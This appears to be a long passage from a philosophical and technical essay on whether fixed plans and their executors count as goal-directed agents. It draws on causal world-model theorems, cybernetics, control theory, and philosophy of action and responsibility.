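The difference between a plan and whatever produces plans also matters for a group of theorems about what capable agents must learn. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. It uses the same idea of an agent as *Discovering Agents*, which Richens and Everitt had both worked on.

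The proof uses a *policy oracle*, a black box that takes a description of a change $\sigma$ in the environment and returns the best policy $\pi_\sigma$ for the changed environment. An observer can reconstruct how the environment works by querying the oracle with many changes and noting where the returned policy switches.

The mouse world gives a small example of this. Take away the ice, so that the mouse always lands where it heads. The planner knows that $q = 0.9$, and the observer doesn't. The observer tells the planner that, with probability $r$, somebody will put the cheese on the left regardless of where it would have been. The cheese is then on the right with probability $q(1-r)$, and the planner prints "go right" as long as this is above one half. It switches to "go left" at

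$$r = 1 - \frac{1}{2q} = \frac{4}{9}$$

An observer who finds the value of $r$ at which the plan changes can solve for $q$ and get 0.9. If the observer sees only two plans, "go right" for $r = 0.44$ and "go left" for $r = 0.45$, they can still infer that $q$ is between 0.893 and 0.909. If they see only "go right" at $r = 0$ and assume the planner is competent, they learn only that $q$ is at least one half.

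The observer can estimate $q$ even if the planner is imperfect. *Regret* is the shortfall in expected utility compared with the best policy. If the planner tolerates a regret of up to 0.1, it may switch anywhere between $r = 0.39$ and $r = 0.5$, and the observer's estimate of $q$ will fall between 0.82 and 1. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that, when the regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it. They also prove that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they consider, the oracle's answers determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the utility, including variables that the system never observes.

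The theorem is thus about the whole map. A planner can supply such a map if its inputs can describe the changes, and so can a training process that starts again in each changed environment. A fixed plan gives the same steps for every $\sigma$, and "go right" has a regret of 1 when the cheese is certain to be on the left. The plan fails the theorem's premise, so the theorem can't be used to infer what knowledge the plan contains or what went into it.

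A network with frozen weights can also supply the map if it receives $\sigma$ as an input. Richens and Everitt focus on adaptation without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment by making random decisions and watching the results, so good decisions require knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. As with the language model discussed earlier, freezing the weights rules out adaptation only if information about the change can't reach the policy in some other way.

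The theorems have two limits that matter for plans. They require the system to cope with a very large set of changes, covering every variable in the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer would still take some causal knowledge. They also apply only to decisions that don't affect utility through the environment, such as diagnosing a patient or classifying a picture. Most plans work by changing the environment one step at a time, so the theorems don't cover them. Richens and Everitt think the second restriction mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect the results to extend beyond it.

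### New goals in the same world

A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), drops that restriction, but it keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. It treats an agent as a map from a goal and the history so far to an action. Its main theorem is that any such agent that is reasonably competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract the model from the agent's policy alone.

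The extraction works by offering the system a choice of bets. On the ice, the observer might ask the mouse to head right from the middle 100 times, walking back after each slide, and to commit itself with its first move to one of two results: landing on the right at most $r$ times, or more than $r$ times. For small $r$ a competent mouse bets on "more". It switches to "at most" when $r$ reaches about 75, which tells the observer that $p$ is about 0.75. The theorem limits the error for a transition of probability $P$ to

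$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the greatest number of successive sub-goals the system can handle and $\delta$ is its failure rate relative to the best possible system. For $P = 0.75$ and $n = 101$, the limit is about 0.06 with no failures and about 0.09 if the system succeeds only half as often as it could.

The theorem doesn't cover systems that only need to get the next step right. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such a system's policy. A mouse that has to reach the right-hand square in one move needs to know which move is more likely to get it there, but not how likely.

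Another reason the theorem doesn't cover fixed plans is that they don't take a goal as an input. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example that shows how little knowledge a successful plan may contain. A system starts in the middle of five squares in a row. Each attempt to move left succeeds with probability $p_L$ and each attempt to move right with probability $p_R$, and a failed attempt leaves the system where it was. Moving outwards from either end square returns it to the middle. The goal is to reach one of the ends and then get back to the middle on the next step. "Always go left" succeeds with probability $p_L$ and "always go right" with probability $p_R$, and no policy can do better than the higher of the two. If $p_L = 0.6$ and $p_R = 0.8$, blindly repeating "right" is optimal. The only knowledge of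 the world behind this plan is the comparison somebody made between the two probabilities when choosing it.

Richens and colleagues point out that the *good regulator theorem* of 1970 establishes, under strong assumptions, that the best controller acts deterministically. People often cite the theorem as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. But a controller that does the same thing in every situation can be deterministic, so they don't regard meeting this condition as meaningful evidence of a model. A plan that runs without problems isn't meaningful evidence of one either.

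Cifuentes extends the 2025 theorem to systems that act partly at random and can't observe everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance over a set of tasks. Nayebi remarks that constant policies can be enough for immediate control but fail when a task needs coordination over several steps. That is true across a varied set of tasks, but Cifuentes's example shows that a constant policy can still be optimal for one task in a predictable world.

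Competence at many goals is also less demanding than the adaptation that the causal definition requires. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. A frozen policy might reach any square in any order on normal ice, and so contain an accurate model of that ice, but still go the wrong way when the slipping reverses. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the system uses it to plan.

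## Does goal-directed behaviour need feedback while it runs?

Pursuing a goal may require feedback, meaning that a system has to register how far it still is from the goal and correct itself. A 3D printer that keeps laying plastic after its part has fallen over, for example, doesn't look as if it is trying to make anything. If feedback is required, a fixed plan stops being goal-directed as soon as it starts to run. However, the best-known early paper to tie purpose to feedback made an exception that fits fixed plans rather well.

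### Purposeful behaviour without feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, wanted a single classification of behaviour for animals and machines. They call behaviour *active* if the object supplies its own energy, which excludes a thrown stone. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. They call purposeful behaviour *teleological* only if it has *feedback*, meaning that signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way. Teleological behaviour may also be *predictive*, as when a cat runs towards the place where a mouse will be.

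This allows for purposeful behaviour without feedback. A snake can strike at a frog so fast that nerve signals from its eyes would probably not reach its muscles in time to correct the movement. Somebody can also set a machine to hit a lamp even if the machine cannot detect light.

Rosenblueth and colleagues then seem to withdraw the exception. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time" to direct it. The two claims are compatible if the signals can arrive before the movement starts. The snake sees the frog and aims before it strikes, and only the strike itself runs without feedback. Similarly, the slicer receives information about the print bed before the file is final. Calling these early signals negative feedback is a stretch, since there is no error yet to correct, but they do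 distinguish an aimed strike from a random one.

The printer without its slicer is harder to classify. On their account a gun is not purposeful, because reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it works, whereas a torpedo that seeks its target is intrinsically purposeful. Yet a gun aimed at a lamp seems very similar to their light-insensitive machine. The snake differs from the gun because it does its own aiming, so the printer resembles the gun when considered alone and the snake when considered together with the slicer. The classification depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary, as it did under the causal definition.

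"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argues that someone who decides to drink a glass of water selects a purpose and doesn't command particular muscles to contract in a particular sequence. This account of voluntary action suits the planner better than the printer, because a G-code file contains only the sequence of commands, not their purpose.

Feedback can also make things worse. If a machine that follows a moving light overshoots, it turns back towards the light, and it may swing further each time until it misses altogether. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" compares this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass towards the mouth. A fixed plan can't fail in this way, since it makes no corrections. For a moving target, though, the paper considers continuous feedback more effective than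 a strike that isn't corrected on the way.

The philosopher Richard Taylor replied a few years later. He noted that the essay had become more important with the rise of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, which Wiener had helped to found.

### The goose and the missing egg

When a greylag goose rolls a stray egg back to its nest, the movement seems to be only partly guided by feedback. The goose stretches its neck over the egg and pulls it back with the underside of its bill. *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, 1938) reports that if someone took the egg away once the goose had begun to pull, the goose kept drawing its bill back to the nest as though the egg were still there. But the side-to-side movements that normally keep a wobbling egg on course stopped.

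The paper's title refers to these two components. A *taxis* is a movement that a stimulus steers throughout, here the sideways balancing. The *instinctive behaviour pattern*, now usually called a *fixed action pattern*, is the pull towards the nest, which seems to need a stimulus only to start it. On this reading, the goose corrects for the egg's sideways position (closed-loop) but, once started, keeps pulling whether or not there is an egg (open-loop), much as a printer can regulate its nozzle temperature without sensing the part.

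The goose may be using feedback after all. *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration, simulates the goose as a feedback controller and shows that its movement also continues if the variable it controls suddenly disappears. Similarly, a thermostat whose sensor has been moved outdoors in winter keeps heating because the reading never reaches the set temperature. The heating looks unresponsive even though the thermostat works by feedback.

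Removing the egg therefore doesn't settle whether the pull uses feedback. A better experiment would be to leave the egg in place and disturb it, for instance by holding it back slightly with a thread, to see whether the goose pulls harder. Similarly, a printer that keeps moving after its part has gone may have no camera, or it may have one that has stopped working.

### Recovering from a disturbance

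Some AI alignment researchers use recovery from disturbances to define optimisation. An *optimising system* tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it along the way. A team building a house qualifies because the builders would replace a few walls if someone removed them overnight. A satellite doesn't qualify, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

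A program that computes the square root of 2 by trial and correction also qualifies. It tries to make $(x^2-2)^2$ as small as possible by repeatedly adjusting its estimate $x$ against the slope:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.1 \times 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

Starting from 1, the estimates are 1.4, 1.422, 1.409 and so on, settling at 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 1.2 halfway through, the program makes different corrections and still arrives at 1.414.

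Suppose someone records the corrections from the first run, which begin $+0.4$, $+0.022$ and $-0.013$, and plays them back as a fixed plan. The playback also reaches 1.414 if it starts from 1, but it reaches 1.614 if it starts from 1.2. Any disturbance during the playback carries over unchanged to the final answer, as it does with the satellite. Only the program is an optimising system, although the recording contains the same steps.

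The definition applies to whole physical systems and doesn't require them to contain an agent. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimising system. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The robot also makes the system *retargetable*, since a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it push the ball uphill, whereas no tiny change to the ball would do that. A printer is unusual because it is very easy to retarget, by swapping the file, but hardly robust.

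The definition is harder to apply to planners. A program could find the minimum of a suitable function in one step, by working out algebraically where the slope is zero. It optimises something, but it has no running estimate that anyone could disturb. The toy mouse's planner, which multiplies two brackets and checks the sign, is a program of this kind. The definition could be applied to the whole computer, which still moves from a starting configuration to a target one, but it would then test whether the computer survives interference, which has little to do with the quality of its plans. The definition also depends on which targets an observer considers interesting. A metal bar with one hot end moves reliably towards an even temperature from almost any starting point, but few people would call it an optimiser.

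On a closely related view, an agent is a device that creates a feedback loop between the world and itself. Its supporters accept that some tasks need no such loop. If a car has to follow a precisely known route on an empty road, a programmer can specify every turn in advance. The car needs sensors when there are other vehicles whose positions nobody knows beforehand. On this view, searching for a plan is often itself a feedback loop, because the planner simulates a plan, checks the result and tries to improve it. A planner may therefore receive plenty of feedback before the run, but only from a simulation. Any error in that simulation will show up only during the real run, when nothing can act on it.

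### Searching and steering

Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, argues that people use the term "optimisation process" for two things. *Selection* evaluates many candidates and outputs a good one, so a bad candidate wastes only the time spent evaluating it. *Control* acts on the world as it goes, so every output has consequences. He gives examples instead of a formal definition. A chess program does both, because it considers many moves before playing one, and each move it plays affects the game.

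A guided missile might exercise control without selection. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski supposes that a missile could track its target with a simple model of the world and compute its course from formulas, without comparing alternatives, though he isn't sure that real missiles work this way. A planner whose plan somebody else carries out only does selection. Executing the fixed plan involves neither, because the alternatives have already been compared and nothing steers the execution.

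Demski was responding to work on *mesa-optimisers*, which are trained systems that themselves search for options that score well on some objective. By that search criterion, his missile has no goal, even though it computes how to reach its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues, whose criterion was feedback from the target, treated a target-seeking torpedo as the model of a machine with a purpose of its own. A planner meets the search criterion but not the feedback one, because it gets no feedback from the target during the run. Neither criterion works well as a complete account of goal-directedness, since each excludes a system that reliably reaches a particular outcome for a reason.

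A system is not less capable just because it does not search. Heating a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F does not require a program that compares heating schedules, because the heater can simply stay on until the water reaches 102°F. Engineers often use search because they have not been able to derive the right rule.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, place a loop of acting, sensing and adapting inside every agent. They build on Kenton and colleagues' idea and propose three conditions for what they call *functional agency*:

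- The system can generate actions towards some objective, based on information from its environment.
- It can represent how its actions are related to outcomes.
- It can adapt its behaviour when that relationship changes, so that its performance holds up or improves.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree. An advanced robotic gripper, for example, can adjust its policy if one of its fingers becomes less responsive. A running plan meets none of the three conditions, but its planner might meet all of them, depending on what information it receives and when.

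Miehling and colleagues justify the third condition by saying that a system that didn't adapt couldn't maintain goal-directed behaviour over time. That is a good reason to require adaptation of an AI system that works for weeks in a changing office, but a weaker reason to require it for a ten-minute print, during which the relation between actions and outcomes usually stays the same.

They also deny functional agency to a thermostat, which has no model of outcomes and doesn't adapt. Yet a thermostat uses negative feedback, so its behaviour is teleological by the 1943 definition. It would keep switching on a heater that somebody had altered to cool the room, because it can't learn from temperature feedback what its own actions do.

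### What information can buy

How much does a system lose by not sensing? For a single step, there is a mathematical limit. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, published in 2000, treat control as the reduction of uncertainty about a system's state. They measure the uncertainty by its *entropy*, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a state that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let $X$ be the state before the controller acts and $C$ the controller's setting. The *mutual information* $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits by which knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero for an open-loop controller, since its setting has nothing to do with the state. The main result is

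$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the entropy that a controller with a sensor removes, and $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the most that any of the available actions could remove blind. Each bit of information therefore buys at most one extra bit of reduction.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a later and longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, gives a proof that explains why. After a controller takes a reading, it is in the same position as a blind controller that starts with, on average, $I(X;C)$ less uncertainty. Its next action can't remove more uncertainty than the best blind action could. The proof requires $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ to be the maximum over all possible starting distributions, because a reading can leave the controller facing any of them.

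Their example is a single bit, 0 or 1, that the controller can either leave alone or flip. Suppose both values are equally likely and the controller wants a 0. Without a sensor it can remove nothing, because a flipped fair coin is still a fair coin. With a perfect sensor it flips the bit whenever it reads 1, always ends with 0, and removes the full 1 bit. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the controller ends with a 1 in 10% of cases, and the remaining entropy is

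$$-0.1 \log_2 0.1 - 0.9 \log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47$$

It has therefore removed about 0.53 bits, which is exactly the information that its sensor supplied.

Information doesn't always improve control this much. Suppose the bit is already 0 with probability 0.9 and the controller uses the same sensor. The sensor supplies about 0.21 bits of information. But if the controller flips the bit on every reading of 1, the bit still ends up as 1 in 10% of cases, the same as if the controller had done nothing. A reading of 1 is as likely to be a sensor error as a real 1, so the controller has no reason to prefer flipping the bit to leaving it alone.

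The result has two limitations that matter for plans. First, entropy measures how certain the final state is, not whether it is the right one. Touchette and Lloyd accept this and call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control. Second, according to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the version of the inequality for several steps is very weak. It adds up the information that each current state supplies but leaves out the connection between earlier measurements and the present action, so some strategies may violate it, and the only guarantee is that at least one strategy satisfies it.

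Whether a system needs a sensor depends on what the available actions do to differences between states. Flipping a bit preserves them, so a blind controller makes no progress. Some processes make them grow. Touchette and Lloyd simulate one in which each value follows from the last by

$$x_{n+1} = r x_n (1 - x_n), \qquad r = 3.7825$$

If $x$ is exactly 0.7356, it stays there. But near that value an error grows by a factor of about 1.78 at each step, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 0.01 after four steps. The controller measures $x$ and adjusts $r$ slightly whenever $x$ comes close to the target, which keeps $x$ there from step 50 to step 150. When the controller switches off, the erratic jumps return at once. A fixed list of adjustments could not do this if the starting value of $x$ were unknown, because every available action increases the initial uncertainty. To keep the uncertainty from growing,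 a controller needs at least $\log_2 1.78 \approx 0.83$ bits of information per step near the target.

### Plans that work without sensing

Other actions turn different states into the same state, and then a fixed plan can do very well. For example, suppose a cart starts in one of five cells in a row with a wall at each end. Each cell is equally likely, so the cart's position has an entropy of $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. The plan is "right, right, right, right". A cart that reaches the last cell stays there because the wall blocks it, and four moves are enough from any starting cell. The entropy falls from 2.32 bits to 1.92, 1.37, 0.72 and finally 0, without the use of a sensor.

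This is consistent with the inequality. If we treat the four moves as a single action, $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is 2.32 bits and the information term is 0. Touchette and Lloyd say that a controller needs no information if its actions can map several states to one. The wall makes this possible. If the cells formed a ring, each "right" would shift the cart's possible positions round by one, and a controller would need 2.32 bits from a sensor to be sure of bringing the cart to a chosen cell.

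Repeating the command can also protect against some disturbances during the run. If each "right" has a 10% chance of doing nothing, four of them move a cart from the first cell to the last with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, while eight do so with a probability above 99.9%. An eight-step plan also works if somebody pushes the cart back to the first cell, as long as at least four working moves remain. A system without feedback can therefore have some robustness. The cart, the walls and a long enough plan together form a modest optimising system by the definition given above, at least until the plan runs out.

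Factories can use the same principle to line up parts. In 1993 the roboticist Ken Goldberg studied flat parts with straight edges that arrive at unknown angles. He proved that a gripper with two parallel jaws can use a fixed sequence of squeezes, without a sensor, to narrow down the angle of any such part as far as the symmetry of its width allows. Any part is equally wide between the jaws after half a turn, so most parts are left with two possible orientations, half a turn apart. He also gave an algorithm for finding the shortest sequence.

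A frictionless rectangular part twice as long as it is wide shows how this works. As the jaws close, the part turns in whichever direction makes it narrower between them. If its long axis starts within about 27° of the squeezing direction, the jaws end up holding its short ends; otherwise, they end up holding its long sides. One squeeze therefore reduces all possible angles to two. If the gripper then opens, turns by 45° and squeezes again, the long axis starts 45° from the squeezing direction in both cases, so the jaws end up holding the long sides whatever the original angle was. The part's shape plays the same role as the wall in the cart example.

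These plans are robust only to the kinds of change that the wall or the jaws can correct for. Suppose somebody rewires the cart's motor after the plan is final, so that "right" now drives it left. The plan still removes 2.32 bits of uncertainty, but it now takes the cart from any starting cell to the first cell, which is the wrong place. To handle this change, a system needs counterfactual adaptation, which the causal definition tests for.

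Sensing the cart's position wouldn't be enough. We can compare the fixed plan with two other ways of driving the cart. One is a feedback rule, "if you are not in the last cell, go right", which runs indefinitely. The other is a planner that learns how the motor is wired and then writes four steps, which the cart carries out without feedback.

| Way of driving the cart | Starts in a different cell | Someone returns it to the first cell after step 4 | Motor reversed before the run |
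|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, already written | Reaches the last cell | Stays in the first cell | Ends in the first cell |
| Feedback rule | Reaches the last cell | Reaches the last cell | Ends in the first cell |
| Informed planner, blind run | Reaches the last cell | Stays in the first cell | Reaches the last cell |

With the motor reversed, the feedback rule fails, as the mouse's fixed rule did on reversed ice, even though the sensor shows that the cart isn't in the last cell. The informed planner succeeds by writing "left" four times. A system can therefore reach a target despite disturbances without being able to adapt when its actions have different effects, and vice versa.

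## Whose action is a step that nobody can change any more?

Suppose two printers run the same file and make identical movements. A technician sits beside one, satisfied with how the job is going, and never touches the controls. The other printer is in a locked room. Philosophers of action study the difference between what people do and what merely happens. Some of their accounts distinguish these two runs, while others treat them alike.

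### The driver who coasts downhill

Harry Frankfurt argued in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that a movement is an action if it is under the person's guidance while it is going on, whatever caused it. His example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver likes the speed and direction, so he leaves the controls alone. The car's movement is still under his guidance because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so fairly effectively. Di Nucci, who wants to revive Frankfurt's account, calls guidance a passive form of control in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013).

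Guidance is a counterfactual condition, because it depends on whether anyone would adjust the movement if something threatened it now. The technician's run meets this condition, unlike the run in the locked room, although a film of the two nozzles would show no difference. The causal definition of Kenton and colleagues is also counterfactual, but it treats both printers alike because it depends on how the planner would have responded to an earlier change.

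It also matters who would do the adjusting. Frankfurt compares a spider walking with a spider whose legs a boy moves by pulling strings. The first spider's walk is active, though at what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a low level. The boy guides the second spider's legs. If a motor then replays a recording of his pulls, neither the boy nor the spider guides the legs. Likewise, nobody guides the printer in the locked room. In the watched run, the technician guides the printer, but may not know what the part is for. The planner guides neither run because it had finished before they began.

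A technician who can only switch the printer off has a veto, which is a weaker kind of control than the driver's guidance. Frankfurt's full definition requires a readiness to make "compensatory adjustments" that help the behaviour succeed. The driver can steer around a pothole and carry on, but cutting the power never helps finish a part.

Throwing a dart is a harder test of Frankfurt's condition. The thrower can call off the throw during the backswing, but the last part of the arm's movement is over before the thrower could see an error and correct it. Read strictly, the condition would mean that the throw stops being an action just before the dart leaves the hand, which is hard to believe. A defender could reply that guidance applies to the throw as a whole, most of which the thrower can still stop, and that the dart's flight is only an effect of the action. The philosopher Donald Davidson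 similarly held that people act by moving their bodies and that the rest is up to nature. On that view, the user's action was pressing "start", and the ten hours of nozzle movements are an effect of it, like the dart's flight.

### Can earlier agency be enough?

Davidson is also the best-known defender of the rival account, which says that something is an action because of what caused it. In 1963 he argued that people do something intentionally, under a particular description, only if a suitable reason causes it. The reason is a desire for something and a belief that the action, so described, will help to bring it about. Someone who flips a switch to light a room wants light and believes that flipping the switch will provide it.

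The user who starts the print intentionally makes a bracket. But the user has no beliefs about the nozzle's five-thousandth movement, so the user does not do it intentionally under that description. Only the slicer calculated that movement individually, and it is doubtful whether a slicer wants or believes anything.

Frankfurt objected that causal theories put the whole difference between actions and mere happenings in the past. If a random number generator happened to produce the same file as the slicer, the printer would move in the same way, and nobody could tell from the movements which file was planned. A causal theorist can accept this, because a difference that lies only in history can still be real, as it is between a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery.

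A more serious problem is that the right reason can cause the right result in the wrong way. In a standard example, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man wanted his enemy dead and his shot led to the death, yet he didn't intentionally kill him in this way. Di Nucci thinks such cases trouble us because the man has no control over the pigs, and takes this as a reason to make control central to the theory.

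A plan can also lead to a finished print by luck. For example, the part might come loose despite its brim, slide against a clamp left on the bed, and stay there until the job is done. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser tried to exclude such luck by requiring, among other things, that the action unfold roughly as the agent's evidence indicated, or else show a reliable skill. A fixed plan can do well on this requirement without anyone watching, as long as the brim holds the part down as the slicer calculated. But Mele and Moser also require the agent to be following the plan while acting. During the print, the printer is following the plan, but any intention behind it belongs to somebody else.

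Mele later challenged the coasting example directly with two counterexamples, which Carter (2023) describes in *The Coast is Not Clear*, a student essay written for a course Mele taught. In the first, a demon would paralyse the driver if he tried to intervene, but he never tries, so the demon does nothing. In the second, a reckless driver has resolved to keep coasting no matter what. Mele concludes that both drivers are acting, partly because their intention to coast helps cause the coasting, although the first could not have intervened and the second was unwilling to.

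Frankfurt can't easily reject the case of the demon, because he had used a similar one himself. In 1969 he described a person who acts for his own reasons while somebody else stands ready to force him if he wavers, and he held that this person is responsible for what he does. Di Nucci argues in another paper that this conflicts with the guidance account, since someone who couldn't have changed course was not guiding the movement.

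Carter simply rejects cases like the demon, and answers the case of the reckless driver by distinguishing two senses of "prepared". The driver does not intend to brake, but he is able to. If he saw his family standing in the road, he would presumably change his mind and stop. Carter thinks this ability is all the preparedness an action needs.

The unwatched printer has neither the intention nor the ability, so it resembles the driver with the demon more than the reckless one. Mele counts that driver's coasting as an action partly because the driver, who is in the car, intends to coast the whole way down. A planner that has shut down has no intention during the run, so we can't infer from Mele's verdict that the printer's steps are somebody's action. His examples show at most that an action doesn't need someone who could intervene. They leave open whether it also needs someone who has an intention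 at the time.

A third position combines the two accounts. *Die Natur der menschlichen Handlung in Bezug auf Frankfurts Handlungstheorie*, an essay on Frankfurt's theory, argues that an action needs causal reasons to start it, an aim to direct it and guidance to carry it out. The reasons and the aim shape a fixed plan before it runs, but the plan then runs without guidance.

### Why a step happens now, and why it happens at all

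Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) helps explain how the planner can matter so much to a step without being present when it happens. A *triggering cause* is an event that makes a process start when it does. A *structuring cause* is whatever arranged things so that the trigger has that effect. Dretske later gave the example of a terrorist who wires a bomb to the ignition of a general's car. The general triggers the explosion by turning the key, but nobody would say that he killed himself, because the terrorist's wiring is why the key set off a bomb instead of only starting the engine.

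During a print, the end of one step usually triggers the next, so the triggering happens in the executor. The structuring causes are the planner's work, which put that step next in the file, and the engineering that makes the printer execute such commands. Interventions can distinguish the two kinds of cause. If the user presses "start" an hour later, the same movements happen an hour later, whereas giving the planner a different description of the bed changes the movements themselves.

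A skilled throw fits this scheme well. Seeing an opening triggers the throw, and years of practice have shaped the movement. That practice explains how the arm moves even if the thrower doesn't correct it in the last fraction of a second.

But Dretske would have treated the thrower and the printer differently. He thought a system acts for its own reasons when, through its own learning, an internal state has come to control its movements because of what that state indicates. Practice gave the thrower's internal states this kind of control. A thermostat is wired as it is for its engineer's reasons, and by the same standard the printer has no reason of its own to lay a brim. Whether the planner has one depends on whether it learned what brims do from earlier prints or its developers wrote the rule.

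### Why settle a plan in advance?

People often bind themselves to a later action, which would be odd if agency required guidance at every moment. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives two reasons why they do this. People have limited time to deliberate, and they have to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. Someone who has decided to take Tuesday's train can arrange a meeting for that afternoon and stop thinking about which train to take. This works only if the plan is fairly stable, since a person who reconsidered every decision at every step would gain nothing from having made it.

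The same reasoning can justify an unwatched print. Suppose a five-hour job has 200 layers and fails one time in ten, and that checking a layer pauses the printer for half a minute. Checking every layer would add 100 minutes to each job and save at most 30 minutes on average, a tenth of five hours. It makes sense to let the job run and throw away the occasional failed print, unless a failure does more damage than wasting plastic and time.

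Unlike a printer's file, though, Bratman's plans are partial and revocable. A traveller can decide on the train now and the seat later, and a sensible traveller reconsiders on hearing that the line is closed. Bratman stressed that an intention formed today cannot directly control what the person does tomorrow. It works through the person, who must still have the intention tomorrow and still see no reason to drop it. A G-code file comes much closer to controlling later actions directly, since the printer cannot reconsider whether to continue.

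Bratman's account therefore gives more support to the claim that fixing a plan is rational than to the claim that the fixed steps are actions. A thrower has to decide in advance to throw when a teammate breaks free, because there is no time to deliberate once the arm is moving. But the thrower is still holding the ball when the teammate breaks free, and can decide to keep it.

### Tracing responsibility back

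In ethics and law, people often need to hold someone responsible for an event that nobody could control when it happened. The usual solution is *tracing* responsibility to an earlier action. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Taylor (2010), in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, calls responsibility *direct* when it is not traced in this way.

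If control is necessary for direct responsibility, nobody is directly responsible for a step in the locked room. Any responsibility has to come from an earlier choice, such as the user's decision to start the job or a developer's decision to release the planner. Tracing responsibility to such a choice explains how somebody can be answerable for a step even though nobody had control during the run, but it doesn't show that anyone was still acting when the step happened.

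Manuel Vargas argued in "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005) that philosophers rely on tracing too readily. Tracing works only if the person could reasonably have foreseen the outcome when making the earlier choice, and Vargas thinks this condition often fails in cases where we still want to hold the person responsible. His best-known example is Jeff, who at fifteen deliberately turned himself into a jerk because jerks seemed popular with girls. Decades later, as a manager, Jeff lays people off cruelly without noticing that he is being cruel. He seems responsible for this, but no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs.

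John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied that the outcome needs to be foreseeable only in broad terms. The young Jeff could have known that he would treat some people badly. Similarly, a printer's user can know that parts sometimes come loose without foreseeing that this one will at layer 140.

Fixed plans are in one respect easier to trace than Jeff's character, because every step exists in the file before the run starts. Anyone able to read or simulate the file can know exactly what the executor will do, though the effects of the steps remain uncertain. But a user who receives 100,000 lines of G-code can't reasonably be expected to foresee the harm from a sequence in them, even if they could find it in principle, so tracing the harm to that user faces Vargas's objection.

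Tracing works well for a throw because the delay is short. If a child runs into the path of a ball, what matters is whether the thrower should have expected it when letting go a second earlier. A plan that runs for weeks leaves far more time for events that nobody could have expected at the start.

### Are planner and executor one agent?

So far the planner and the executor have been separate candidates, but perhaps they act together. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a formal criterion by which, roughly, a group counts as one agent if treating it as a single rational, goal-directed system correctly predicts its behaviour, including under interventions.

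Jørgensen and colleagues start with single agents. They count a variable's rule as an agent with a given utility if it responds rationally to that utility in every context, which usually means picking whatever gives the highest expected utility. Every rule passes this test if the utility is the same whatever happens, so they call an agent *non-trivial* only if it behaves differently in at least two contexts.

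For groups, they compare a detailed model with a coarser one that merges or drops variables. A map $\tau$ translates detailed outcomes into coarse ones, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions. The coarse model is a valid *abstraction* if, for every intervention $y$ that $\omega$ can translate,

$$\Pr_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V) \mid \text{set } y\big) = \Pr_{\text{coarse}}\big(V^* \mid \text{set } \omega(y)\big)$$

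where $V$ and $V^*$ are the variables of the two models. In words, intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying the result has to give the same answer as simplifying the intervention and using the coarse model. If the coarse model passes and contains an agent where the detailed one had several parts, those parts form a collective agent.

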